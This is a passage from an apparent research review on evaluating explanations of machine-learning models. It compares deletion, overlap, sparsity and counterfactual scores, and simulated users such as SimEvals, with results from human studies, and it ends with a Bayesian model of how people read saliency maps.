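| Gradients | 0.2439 | 85.1% | 0.1418 | 79.0% |

Ranking the five methods by these figures gives a ρ of 0.97 on the reviews and 0.70 on the posts. Much of the agreement comes from the two weakest methods, which rank last on both measures. Of the other three, omission had the best AOPC on the posts, but workers did worst with it. A deletion score therefore seems good enough to reject a poor method, but not to choose among good ones.

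An experiment by Nguyen supports this. When eight of the ten highlighted words in movie reviews were replaced with random ones, the AOPC fell from 0.26 to 0.04 and workers' accuracy fell from about 86% to 65%. Replacing only two words lowered accuracy to about 80%.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also controlled the quality of explanations directly. In the study, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify time series, a task where outside knowledge could not help them. Depending on the group, the highlighted region overlapped the region that actually decided the classification by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but accuracy did not fall further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. If people respond to correctness in steps like this, a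 small improvement in an explanation's score could easily make no difference to them. Participants' ratings were also unreliable, since they correlated with prediction accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations.

### Overlap scores, team accuracy and ratings

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Giang Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested overlap scores on photographs from ImageNet, which covers everyday objects and animals, and Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds. They asked 320 online participants whether an image classifier's label was correct, and measured how often the participants were right. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and most also saw a saliency map or similar training images.

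For Grad-CAM maps on ImageNet, participants' accuracy correlated at 0.22 with IoU, 0.21 with the pointing game and 0.15 with a score that requires an IoU above 0.5. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for a second saliency method on both image sets, every correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07.

A map can overlap the object well without helping anyone judge the label. Maps of dogs often highlighted a broad area of the body, which lies inside a box around the dog but doesn't distinguish one breed from another. Nguyen and colleagues also showed some participants maps from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. On ImageNet, these participants were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% with Grad-CAM maps and 72.4% with no map. The program's maps would probably score well on overlap, although they contain no information about the classifier.

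The correlations cover only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, because the human-drawn boxes mark the true class. A wrong label has no obvious box, so these scores are least applicable to misclassified photographs, which are the errors a person most needs to catch.

According to Baer and colleagues, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) also found no clear link between the faithfulness scores of saliency maps and how well the maps helped participants learn to predict an image classifier's outputs. On some datasets, higher scores went with worse predictions.

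Overlap scores for text have similar problems when the human measure is a rating. HotpotQA's public leaderboard covers systems that answer questions and select the sentences supporting each answer. It ranks them by joint F1, which combines the answer's overlap with the true one and the selected sentences' overlap with those that people marked. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) compared this and other scores with the judgements of 75 online workers. Five workers saw the output of each of ten real systems and five artificial ones, such as one with correct answers and random sentences. They rated, among other things, how useful the explanations were and how usable the system was, and the researchers timed them.

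Schuff and colleagues compared scores with human measures using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means the two measures order three pairs out of four the same way. Most of the correlations were below 0.5. Answer scores tracked whether workers thought the answers were correct, but the researchers found no explanation score that clearly matched a particular human rating.

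The sentences that people had marked as the right explanation scored highest on joint F1, by definition, but at least seven other systems had higher usability ratings. One of these gave correct answers and showed every sentence of all ten supplied articles as the explanation, and its joint F1 was only 0.12. With five workers per system, the exact ranking is uncertain, but the result suggests that users may want more context than the benchmark's designers assumed.

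The correlation between joint F1 and the ratings also fell over time, from moderate to weak or negative among newer systems. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful when people optimise for it. They may be right, but each period contained only a few of the ten real systems. If the newer systems also scored similarly to one another, the correlation would have fallen even if nobody had optimised for joint F1.

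### Replacing sparsity with people

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, tried to avoid sparsity scores by putting people in the optimisation loop. They trained 500 decision trees to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms, and another 500 to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Among the trees above a set accuracy, they searched for the one that let people work out its prediction for a given case fastest.

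Testing every tree would have taken too long, so a statistical model estimated response times for untested trees from those of similar tested ones. In choosing the next tree to test, the search favoured trees whose response times were probably short or very uncertain. After ten rounds of eight questions each, it had moved towards trees with the fewest nodes and shortest paths on the mushroom data, but towards trees with the fewest features on the census data. So "sparse" may need a different definition for each dataset, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

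This evidence is only suggestive. Seven machine-learning researchers worked with the census data and nine with the mushroom data, and the differences in response time were not statistically significant. Practice could also have made people faster in later rounds. Lage and colleagues checked this with one person, who became about two seconds faster over ten attempts at the same quiz.

They also ran simulations in which one sparsity measure stood in for the true human preference. Calculating that measure on a small sample of cases could find better trees than calculating a different one precisely. This is a good argument for a small human study over a large automated one, provided people's answers are not too noisy.

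Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested sparsity and deletion scores on more realistic tasks. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with eight versions of Shapley attributions. The scores poorly predicted how clear participants found the explanations or how confident they were in their decisions. None of the versions improved performance, but explanations made participants more confident.

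### Seven scores for counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output. For example, the model might have classified a mushroom as edible if it had no smell. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automated scores with 167 people's ratings of 85 explanations from three datasets, on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. About 24 people rated each explanation for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into an overall quality score. They did not measure performance.

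The seven automated scores included sparsity (here, the number of changed features), the total size of the changes, and the share of the largest SHAP attributions that belonged to changed features. Only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value. The trust score is the edited case's distance from the nearest other class divided by its distance from the class the model now predicts.

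An r of 0.307 means that the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality ratings. With 85 explanations, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.49. The direction of the correlation is less certain than its size, because the questionnaire ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no" and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, a positive correlation would mean that explanations with higher trust scores tended to get worse ratings.

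Combining the scores did not reliably improve predictions of human ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of predictive model and measured R² on explanations held out from training. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average rating, and a negative value means worse than that. The average R² was −0.47 for random forests, the most successful kind, and −1.25 for linear regression.

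In the most detailed example, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best random forest used three scores and reached 0.33. Adding more scores made the best result worse. The 0.33 is probably optimistic, because it is the highest of 127 results on only 25 explanations. With so few explanations per dataset, a model with several inputs can easily fit accidental patterns. The study could reliably detect only a strong combined effect, an R² of about 0.40 or more, so a weaker but useful combination may exist.

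### Why correlations differ between datasets

People may want different things from explanations of different tasks. On the mushroom data, Liedeker and colleagues found that ratings correlated negatively (−0.38 to −0.64) with several scores, including sparsity and diversity (how unrelated the changed features are). They conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. On the obesity data, ratings correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52) with diversity and two other scores, which they interpret as a preference for fuller explanations. They suggest that the number of classes may matter, since the mushroom task has two and the obesity task has seven.

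Pooling the data can cancel out opposite patterns like these. Diversity had a negligible correlation with quality across all 85 explanations, although it correlated with the ratings on two of the three datasets. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because even the smallest gap consistent with the reported ranges, from −0.38 to 0.37, is nearly three times its standard error.

A dataset can also affect what the model learns. In Dong Nguyen's study, single words such as "terrific" often revealed the sentiment of a review, so the words that influenced the model also made sense to workers. The newsgroup classifier relied on less obvious cues. For one email from the atheism group, the highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "seminary" and "question", which were all more common in the Christianity group. Deleting a few of them changed the prediction, so the explanation had a good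 deletion score. The model had predicted "Christianity", but workers guessed "atheism", which was clear from the text. The explanation was faithful, but readers would have needed to know the training data to understand it.

The model's confidence may have hidden part of the relationship between the deletion score and human performance. When the model was more confident, a program had to delete more words to change its prediction, which made the score worse, but workers found the prediction easier to guess. Nguyen accounted for confidence with a regression on the movie reviews. AOPC still predicted workers' accuracy, but AOPC, confidence and the type of prediction together explained only 13% of the variation.

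### How noise in human judgements limits a correlation

Even a perfect score cannot correlate perfectly with noisy human judgements. Suppose each item's average rating is its true value plus a random error. The error is unrelated to the automated score, so it adds nothing to their shared variation, but it does increase the spread of the ratings. The correlation therefore shrinks:

observed r = true r · √R

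R is the reliability of the average rating, meaning the share of its variation that comes from real differences between items. The highest possible correlation is √R. If one person's rating has reliability R₁, the average of k people's ratings has

R = kR₁ / [1 + (k − 1)R₁]

The table shows the resulting limit for two invented values of R₁.

| People per item | Limit if R₁ = 0.05 | Limit if R₁ = 0.20 |
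|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Giang Nguyen and colleagues had only about two people per combination of photograph and explanation. If the table's reliabilities are realistic for their task, the observed correlation of 0.22 between IoU and accuracy could reflect a true correlation of 0.38 to 0.71. Their study is therefore weak evidence that overlap scores are useless for individual images. Noise is a much less plausible explanation for the weak results of the scores that Liedeker and colleagues tested. They describe agreement between individuals as low, but with 24 people per explanation, an observed correlation below 0.1 would still be below about 0.13 after correction for noise.

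Schuff and colleagues cite a study of written explanations in which the best of 11 automated scores had a correlation of 0.39 with people's ratings. People's ratings of clarity and informativeness had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, which gives a rough idea of how high a correlation could go. The second figure may be inflated, since someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything, but it suggests that noise in the ratings was not the main reason for their low correlation with the automated scores.

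Researchers can reduce noise by recruiting more people or by having the same people judge everything. Lage and colleagues first recruited different online workers for each decision tree. The average response times for two trees were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of 3.0 and 2.3 seconds, so variation between people hid any real difference. A full search with groups of that size would have cost about $1,000. They switched to a small group who answered questions about every tree, which greatly reduced the variation but meant they could learn from the habits of only seven to nine people.

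## Simulated users that act on explanations

A simulated user is a program that receives what a study participant would see, such as a review with LIME weights, and answers the question the participant would be asked. It tests an explanation in use, which deletion, overlap and sparsity scores do not, and it avoids the cost of recruiting people. The simplest simulated users follow a rule that a researcher wrote, and later ones learn from examples.

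### A rule for rejecting predictions

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simulated users as well as on people. They trained classifiers to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, then designated a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy. A prediction counted as trustworthy if the classifier would still have made it with those words removed from the review. The simulated user couldn't rerun the classifier, so it subtracted the untrustworthy words' weights from LIME's explanation, which is a linear model, and rejected the prediction if that model then predicted a different label.

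For example, a classifier rated the review "not bad film" positive. LIME's weights were 0.54 for "not", 0.24 for "bad" and 0 for "film", with a constant of −0.01. An output above 0.50 counts as positive. The table shows what happens when each word in turn is the untrustworthy one.

| Untrustworthy word | Linear model without it | Simulated user's verdict | Classifier without it | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
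| not | 0.23 | reject | 0.10 | reject |
| bad | 0.53 | trust | 0.40 | reject |
| film | 0.77 | trust | 0.80 | trust |

The simulated user makes one mistake, on "bad", because LIME's weights understate how much the prediction depends on that word. Anyone who used the weights correctly would make the same mistake.

The rule predicts what the classifier would output on an edited review, rather than whether the classifier's prediction was correct. This makes it a form of simulation, like the hand-written rules for question-answering models.

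Ribeiro and colleagues scored the verdicts with F1, which combines the share of trusted predictions that were trustworthy with the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted. Across four classifiers and both sets of reviews, F1 was between 91.8 and 96.7 with LIME and between 81.7 and 94.3 with Parzen, an older method based on gradients. With ten randomly chosen words, it was below 15.

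That last figure is largely a result of the rule for rejecting predictions. A random list has no weights to subtract, so the simulated user rejected a prediction whenever the list contained any untrustworthy word. Ten random words are all trustworthy only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so the user rejected nearly every prediction.

The rule also assumes a reader who knows every untrustworthy word, subtracts the weights without error and changes their mind exactly when the total crosses 0.50. Few real readers come close to this, and hardly anyone in Bansal and colleagues' study reported using explanations to check the model's reasoning.

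People may be better at the first step, recognising what shouldn't matter. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to delete words that a newsgroup classifier should not use. With the better method of choosing examples, an average of 200 words were deleted, of which 174 were picked by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. In another test, 27 graduate students saw ten predictions from a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Before they saw explanations, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue and ten trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and three trusted it. The test had no control group, so some of the change may have come from seeing the same pictures twice.

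Another simulated user chose between two classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 20% of the reviews in one class and 10% in the other, but in the test data it appeared equally often in both. They kept pairs of classifiers that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but at least five percentage points apart on the test data. The simulated user read a few explanations, marked any artificial words it found as untrustworthy, and picked the classifier for which it rejected fewer predictions. Across 800 runs, it picked the better classifier more often with LIME than with a greedy method that removes the most influential words one by one. It did best when an algorithm selected examples whose explanations covered many important words with little repetition.

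In a human version, 100 online workers per condition chose between the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting" and one trained on cleaner data. The one trained on cleaner data was more accurate on new web pages, at 69.0% against 57.3%. Workers picked the better classifier more often with LIME than with the greedy method, and more often with selected examples than with random ones. So the simulation identified the right design, but the study compared only four designs, and people chose well with all of them.

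### A classifier as the layperson

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, replaced the written rule with a trained program. They treat an explanation as a message from an explainer E to a layperson L about the output of a classifier C. The message is a handful of words from the input, in no particular order. The layperson sees the message and guesses the classifier's output. Their score is the communication success rate:

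CSR = (1/N) Σ 1[ C(xₙ) = L(E(xₙ, C(xₙ))) ]

The score is the share of the model's predictions that a simulated layperson guesses correctly, as in forward simulation. The layperson is a linear classifier that gives each word a fixed weight. It is deliberately simple, because a powerful program could guess well even with bad explanations.

They then had people act as the layperson. Two annotators each saw the words chosen from 200 movie reviews (IMDB) and 200 sentence pairs (SNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies or contradicts another). For the sentence pairs, the layperson also saw the whole second sentence. The table gives the CSR, as a percentage, for four ways of choosing words to explain the same classifier. For the last of these, they trained the explainer together with the program that acted as the layperson.

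| Words chosen by | IMDB, program | IMDB, people | SNLI, program | SNLI, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing words one at a time | 94.0 | 89.3 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| Gradients | 84.5 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 65.8 |
| Attention | 93.0 | 89.3 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| Explainer trained with the program | 98.5 | 96.8 | 93.5 | 58.0 |

On the reviews, the program and the people ranked the methods the same way, apart from a tie. On the sentence pairs, Spearman's ρ between their rankings is −0.4. Most of the disagreement comes from the jointly trained explainer, which scored highest with the program, by 17 points, and lowest with people, by almost eight. Without it, ρ is 0.5, and the rankings differ only in the order of two methods whose scores with people were two answers out of 400 apart.

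An explainer and a program that learn together can develop a private code, in which a word stands for an output only because they have always used it that way. To prevent this, Treviso and Martins barred common function words from the messages and, by the end of training, gave the explainer the classifier's output only 20% of the time. These measures were not enough on the sentence pairs, but they seem to have been enough on the reviews, perhaps because words like "terrific" point a person and a linear classifier to the same answer.

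Given the words that erasure selected on SNLI, people also matched the true label more often than the classifier's output (83.5% against 72.5%), while the program matched the classifier slightly more often than the truth (73.5% against 70.0%). Annotators had to predict the label and could see one full sentence and part of the other, so many probably worked out the right answer instead of the classifier's. González and colleagues found the same belief bias in reading comprehension.

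### Students that see explanations only in training

A message can also simply reveal the classifier's output. Suppose an explainer highlights the first word of a review when the output is positive and the second word when it is negative. A layperson who has learned this code will guess every output correctly without understanding the classifier. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) therefore showed explanations to simulated users only during training.

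In one method, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples of the teacher's outputs. One copy of the student trains on the outputs alone, and another also receives explanations of those outputs. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without explanations. The value of the explanations is the difference in how often the two copies match the teacher.

With 2,000 movie reviews, a student without explanations matched the teacher 92.6% of the time. Highlights from attention raised agreement to 95.2% and those from integrated gradients to 93.6%, while LIME left it unchanged. A code like the one above lowered agreement to 88.3%, so the method resists that trick. LIME came first of nine on two scores related to deletion, which measure the teacher's output with the highlighted words removed and with only those words kept. Evidently, an explanation can do very well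 on one automated test and not help at all on another.

Results also depend on how the student uses explanations. Pruthi and colleagues gave a student 600 reviews in which people had highlighted the telling phrases. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.5% when they pushed its attention towards those phrases, but was 75.2% when they trained it to predict the same highlights as a second task. Rankings of explanation methods were still moderately consistent across different students and ways of learning, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.52.

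The human version of the test used 30 online workers. Each studied 40 movie reviews with the model's outputs and highlights, then guessed its outputs on 20 reviews without highlights. The model had got half of the reviews wrong. Workers guessed correctly 75% of the time after random highlights, 69% after attention and 68% after LIME. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that attention or LIME highlights are worse than random ones. It doesn't support the program's ranking either. A student model trains on thousands of examples, and 40 may be too few for anyone to learn how a model makes its mistakes.

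*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) extends the method by optimising the explanations themselves to teach a student model. Given the jointly trained explainer's result on SNLI, researchers who do this should also test the explanations on people, because the optimisation rewards whatever helps the student model, whether or not it helps people.

### How SimEvals works

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) presents SimEvals, a three-step framework with simulated users designed to match a particular human study.

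1. **Data generation.** The researcher chooses a dataset, a kind of model to explain, and the question that participants will answer. A program then produces many cases, each with everything a participant would see and the right answer to the question.
2. **Agent training.** A machine-learning model, the agent, learns to predict the right answer from what is on the screen. This corresponds to practice questions with feedback. The researcher trains a separate agent for each kind of explanation.
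3. **Agent testing.** The agent answers new cases. If it is much more accurate with one explanation than with another, the first is a better candidate for a human study.

The agent finds its own way to use the explanation, so nobody has to specify how a reader should use it. Ribeiro and colleagues did have to specify this, with their rule about subtracting weights.

The agent was a neural network that could take either one case or a set of cases as input. Chen and colleagues compared it with people on three tasks. They used Hase and Bansal's human results for forward simulation and ran their own studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the other two tasks. Each study had 80 workers, 20 per condition, and paid them $2.50 each. Each worker practised on 15 cases, with feedback after every five, and then answered 15 more without feedback.

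### Forward simulation

The agent predicted whether a model would classify someone in census data as earning more than $50,000. The table gives the agent's accuracy, in percent, after different numbers of training examples, next to the accuracy of people.

| Explanation | 16 examples | 32 | 100 | 1,000 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 81.9 |
| Anchor | 89.2 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 93.7 | 75.8 |
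| None | 82.3 | 83.7 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 70.7 |

Both orders are the same, but the agent had an easier task. Its LIME explanation included the linear model's prediction. When it received only the weights, its accuracy after 1,000 examples was 96.3%. The agent also received an explanation of the case it had to predict, while Hase and Bansal's participants saw explanations only of other inputs. The gap between 100% and 81.9% therefore reflects differences between the two tests as well as between programs and people.

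### Counterfactual reasoning

In the second task, workers saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, and judged whether the price would go up if the length increased. A formula generated the prices, and a model learned to predict them. For half of the items the formula was

price = 30 + (h − h\*)² − (l − l\*)²

where h and l are height and length, and h\* and l\* are turning points that differed from item to item. For the other half, the signs of the two squared terms were reversed. Chen and colleagues trained a new model for each item, so that the agent couldn't simply memorise where one model's prices rise and fall.

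The formula shows why LIME's attribution helps and SHAP's does not. Suppose l\* is 12, and the lengths in the data are spread evenly from 7 to 17. At a length of 11.5 the price is rising, with a slope of +1, and at 12.5 it is falling, with a slope of −1. A linear model fitted closely around each item would recover those slopes, so the sign of LIME's weight gives the answer. SHAP instead compares the item's length with the average over the data. If the model has learned the formula exactly, the SHAP value is 25/3 − (l − 12)², which is about 8.1 at both lengths even though the right answers are opposite.

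The results fit this analysis. A GAM (generalised additive model) predicts by adding up a separate curve for each feature, and its explanation is the height of each curve. The ranges given for people are 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | 4 examples | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.9 | 94.5 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 69.4 ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 56.3 | 52.5 | 57.3 | 64.9 | 41.4 ± 6.1 |
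| GAM | 56.0 | 53.5 | 57.3 | 63.5 | 45.7 ± 7.2 |
| None | 52.1 | 55.6 | 57.9 | 60.3 | 48.6 ± 5.6 |

LIME's lead was statistically significant among people, and no other difference was.

Few of the workers who saw LIME probably scored near the average of 69.4%. Their scores had a standard deviation of 28 points, twice that of the group without explanations. If 39% of them had learned to use the weights and answered everything correctly, while the rest guessed, the average would be 69.4% and the standard deviation about 26 points. Chen and colleagues also believe that many workers, but not all, learned to use LIME. If so, the agent is a good model only of the workers who learned to use the weights.

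### Finding a fault in the training data

The third task was to detect a fault in a model's training data. In the faulty datasets, the average age, 38, replaced the real age of some people who earned more than $50,000. A single case can't reveal such a fault, so the agent received a set of cases with the model's predictions and explanations. The columns below give the number of cases in a set.

| Explanation | 1 case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | People |
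|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2 | 84.0 | 99.8 | 100 | 67.4 ± 11.5 |
| GAM | 64.8 | 87.7 | 100 | 100 | 64.4 ± 7.2 |
| LIME | 55.2 | 56.9 | 64.5 | 75.9 | 48.0 ± 5.4 |
| Predictions only | 57.5 | 57.4 | 58.2 | 67.3 | 40.7 ± 5.2 |

People did significantly better with SHAP and GAM than with LIME or the predictions alone. LIME was clearly the best on the furniture, but here people did no better than chance with it. The agent also scored much lower with LIME than with SHAP or GAM, so there is no single best explanation to recommend.

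The agent also helped with designing the study. Its accuracy fell sharply with ten cases or fewer, so the researchers concluded that workers would need to see many more. They showed workers 1,000 cases at a time as scatter plots. The agent received the raw numbers, which is another difference between its input and the workers'.

### Why a rank correlation of 0.2 can be good news

The furniture task shows that a rank correlation can be misleading when several conditions are nearly equal. After 1,000 training examples, the agent and the workers rank the four conditions as follows.

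| Explanation | Agent's rank | People's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| GAM | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| None | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 / (4 × 15) = 0.2. LIME is first in both rankings, but the other three are in reverse order.

SHAP, GAM and no explanation are barely distinguishable. They span 4.6 points for the agent, with standard errors of up to 3.1, and 7.2 points for the workers, with overlapping intervals. Spearman's ρ ignores the size of the gaps, so swapping the ranks of SHAP and no explanation lowers it as much as if one were far better than the other. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to interpret only statistically significant differences between agents, because smaller ones may not carry over to people. By that standard the three are tied, and the agent and the workers agree completely.

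The agent's ranking of the conditions also changes with the number of training examples. After 16 examples it is LIME, none, GAM, SHAP, the same as people's, so ρ is 1. After four examples ρ is 0.2 again, and after 100 it is 0.95, allowing for a tie. The workers had practised on 15 cases, but the match at 16 is weak evidence that an agent should practise as much as a person does, because the differences between conditions at that point are small enough to be noise.

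The real evidence for SimEvals is therefore its agreement with humans on large gaps, in only three tasks. The agent picked the best of three conditions in forward simulation, the best of four in the furniture task and the best two of four in the faulty data task. Random guesses would get all three right once in 72 tries. That is encouraging, but Chen and colleagues had reasons to expect each result. The human results for forward simulation already existed, the researchers had predicted that LIME would suit the furniture task, and data scientists in an earlier study had found the same kind of fault using SHAP and GAM. A task where the agent contradicts what researchers expect would be a harder test.

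### What an agent's accuracy measures

An agent's accuracy measures how much information about the right answer is on the screen, in a form the agent can learn to use. Let o be everything on the screen and u the right answer. Whatever method a reader uses to get from o to an answer, their expected accuracy cannot be higher than

E[ maxᵤ P(u | o) ]

which is the accuracy of someone who always gives the most probable answer for what they see. This limit applies to people and programs alike. A well-trained agent comes close to it, so its accuracy usually bounds what people can extract from the same display. In all 11 conditions in the three tables, people scored lower than the agent did in the right-most column.

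The agent's score only estimates the limit, though, and a weak learner will underestimate it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the neural-network agent with one based on decision trees, the new agent scored 48% with LIME after 16 furniture examples and 99.6% after 64, although the explanations held the same information both times. The researchers point out that people still learn better than machines in many domains. In those domains, an agent could reject an explanation that people would find helpful.

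A high score for the agent is much less informative about how people will perform. On the furniture task, the agent's lead over people ranged from 12 points with no explanation to 30 with LIME, so a researcher cannot predict human accuracy by subtracting a fixed amount. Workers also sometimes scored below the 50% expected from guessing. They averaged 41.4% with SHAP on the furniture task and 40.7% with only the predictions on the faulty data, and both intervals lie entirely below 50%. A lack of information would not explain scores this low, but workers may have followed rules that happened to fail on the test cases.

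Such rules could come from pilot studies like those for the furniture task. The instructions first explained that a positive importance score meant a measurement contributed to a high price. Many participants took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price, and relied on that assumption instead of learning from feedback. Chen and colleagues then shortened the definition. Participants also struggled when items had three or more features, so the final study used two. An agent that receives only numbers would score the same with either set of instructions, and might do better with more features.

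The agent's score also does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful to the model. An explanation that encoded the right answer in some arbitrary way would get a perfect score, as it would from the program that played the layperson. Chen and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness and stability separately, and they intend SimEvals to help researchers choose what to test on people, not to replace the test. Researchers who use SimEvals this way have good reason to drop an explanation if a capable agent scores low with it, but should take a high score only as a reason to test the explanation on people.

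### Explanations in sentences

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, applied the same idea to language models that answer questions about a passage. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, received one question with the first model's answer and predicted the first model's answer to another question about the same passage. It made each prediction without an explanation and then with one. The table gives the average gain in exact matches across three models, in percentage points.

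| Explanation of the first answer | Gain |
|---|---|
| A fixed phrase quoting the sentence with the highest attribution | 13.8 |
| A fixed phrase quoting the word or phrase with the highest attribution | −0.3 |
| A fluent sentence written from the attributions | 2.1 |
| A reason the model gave after answering | 3.5 |
| Reasoning the model wrote out before answering | 21.5 |

The large gain from written reasoning may have little to do with understanding a particular model. Hong and Roth gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much. Most of the benefit probably came from help with the passage, such as pointing out that it doesn't contain the answer. This is the simulated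 user's version of belief bias, and a simple way to detect it is to compare the results with those from another model's explanations.

Hong and Roth also trained student models on the explanations, following Pruthi and colleagues, and checked whether the students' gains matched the predictor's. The rank correlation was positive for written reasoning but weak or negative for the fixed phrases built from attributions, so an explanation that helps one program make a prediction may not help another program learn. Each correlation is based on only six numbers, two related scores for each of three models, and compares gains between models instead of between kinds of explanation. The study had no human participants, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely either test matches what people would do.

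## A cognitive model of how people read saliency maps

The agents in SimEvals learn from examples to answer a study's questions, and they may reason in ways no person would. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) instead starts with a theory of how people reason. According to the theory, someone guessing which label an image classifier gave a photograph first assumes that the classifier would choose as they would, an assumption closely related to belief bias. If they then see a saliency map, they compare it with the regions they would have marked to justify each possible label, and move towards the label whose regions match the map better.

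### From a map to a guess

The theory combines the two steps with Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

Here x is the photograph, e is the saliency map, c is one label, and the sum runs over all the candidate labels. The prior, P(c | x), is the probability the person gives to c before seeing the map. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is how likely the person would be to produce this map to justify c. The result, the posterior, is the probability they give to c after seeing the map.

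For the likelihood, Yang and colleagues used

p(e | c, x) = λ · exp[−λ(1 − s)]

where s is the similarity between the map and the person's own drawing for label c. The only free parameter, λ, sets how fast the likelihood falls as the two diverge. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who proposed in 1987 that people generalise from one thing to another less and less as the psychological distance between them grows. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) supports this law with 605,019 human judgements of natural images, though not of saliency maps.

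The similarity is the cosine similarity

s = Σ eᵢdᵢ / [√(Σ eᵢ²) · √(Σ dᵢ²)]

where eᵢ and dᵢ are the values of pixel i in the map and in the drawing. It is 1 if the two have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap.

Suppose the candidate labels are "quill" and "toaster", and the person gives "quill" a prior of 0.3. The map highlights ten squares of the photograph. The person's drawing for each label would also cover ten squares, of which eight overlap with the map for "quill" and four for "toaster". The similarities are 0.8 and 0.4. With λ = 5, the likelihoods are 5e⁻¹ = 1.84 and 5e⁻³ = 0.25, a ratio of about 7.4. The posterior for "quill" is therefore

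(0.3 × 1.84) / (0.3 × 1.84 + 0.7 × 0.25) ≈ 0.76

With λ = 1 it would be only 0.39, and with λ = 10 it would be 0.96.

When there are two labels, the rule simplifies to

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + λ(s₁ − s₂)

so a map changes the person's mind only if it fits one drawing better than the other. This would explain why saliency maps didn't help with the two similar fox species in Müller's review, since people would probably mark the same parts of the animal for both.

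### The experiment

Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs. ResNet-50, an image classifier, had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels they thought the classifier had given. One was always the true label. If the classifier had been wrong, the other was its answer. If it had been right, the other was a class it often confused with the true one.

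A control group of 41 people saw no maps, and the share who chose each label served as the prior. An explanation group of 46 people saw the maps. Other participants outlined the regions that mattered for a label, 65 for the true labels and 72 for the alternatives. The researchers averaged these outlines to get the drawings, then chose the λ that best fitted the explanation group's answers.

The table shows how often people guessed the classifier's label, and how often the theory predicted they would. The percentages follow from the regression coefficients that Yang and colleagues report.

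| Classifier's label | Control group | Explanation group | Theory's prediction for the explanation group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| Wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |

The maps helped people anticipate the model's mistakes, but even with them, people did slightly worse than a coin toss at guessing the mistaken label. The maps made people's guesses less accurate on 33 of the 89 photographs.

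Across the photographs, the predicted and actual shares of correct guesses had a Spearman's ρ of 0.86. Much of this correlation probably comes from the prior, so it supports the theory less strongly than it seems to. The control group did far better on photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, so any prediction that started from the control group's answers would correlate well with the explanation group's. Yang and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and they don't report the correlation for the prior alone.

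### What the drawings add

Three planned comparisons are more informative. In each, Yang and colleagues replaced part of the model and measured how well the altered model predicted the explanation group's answers. They fitted λ on 88 photographs, predicted the answers for the remaining one, and repeated this for every photograph.

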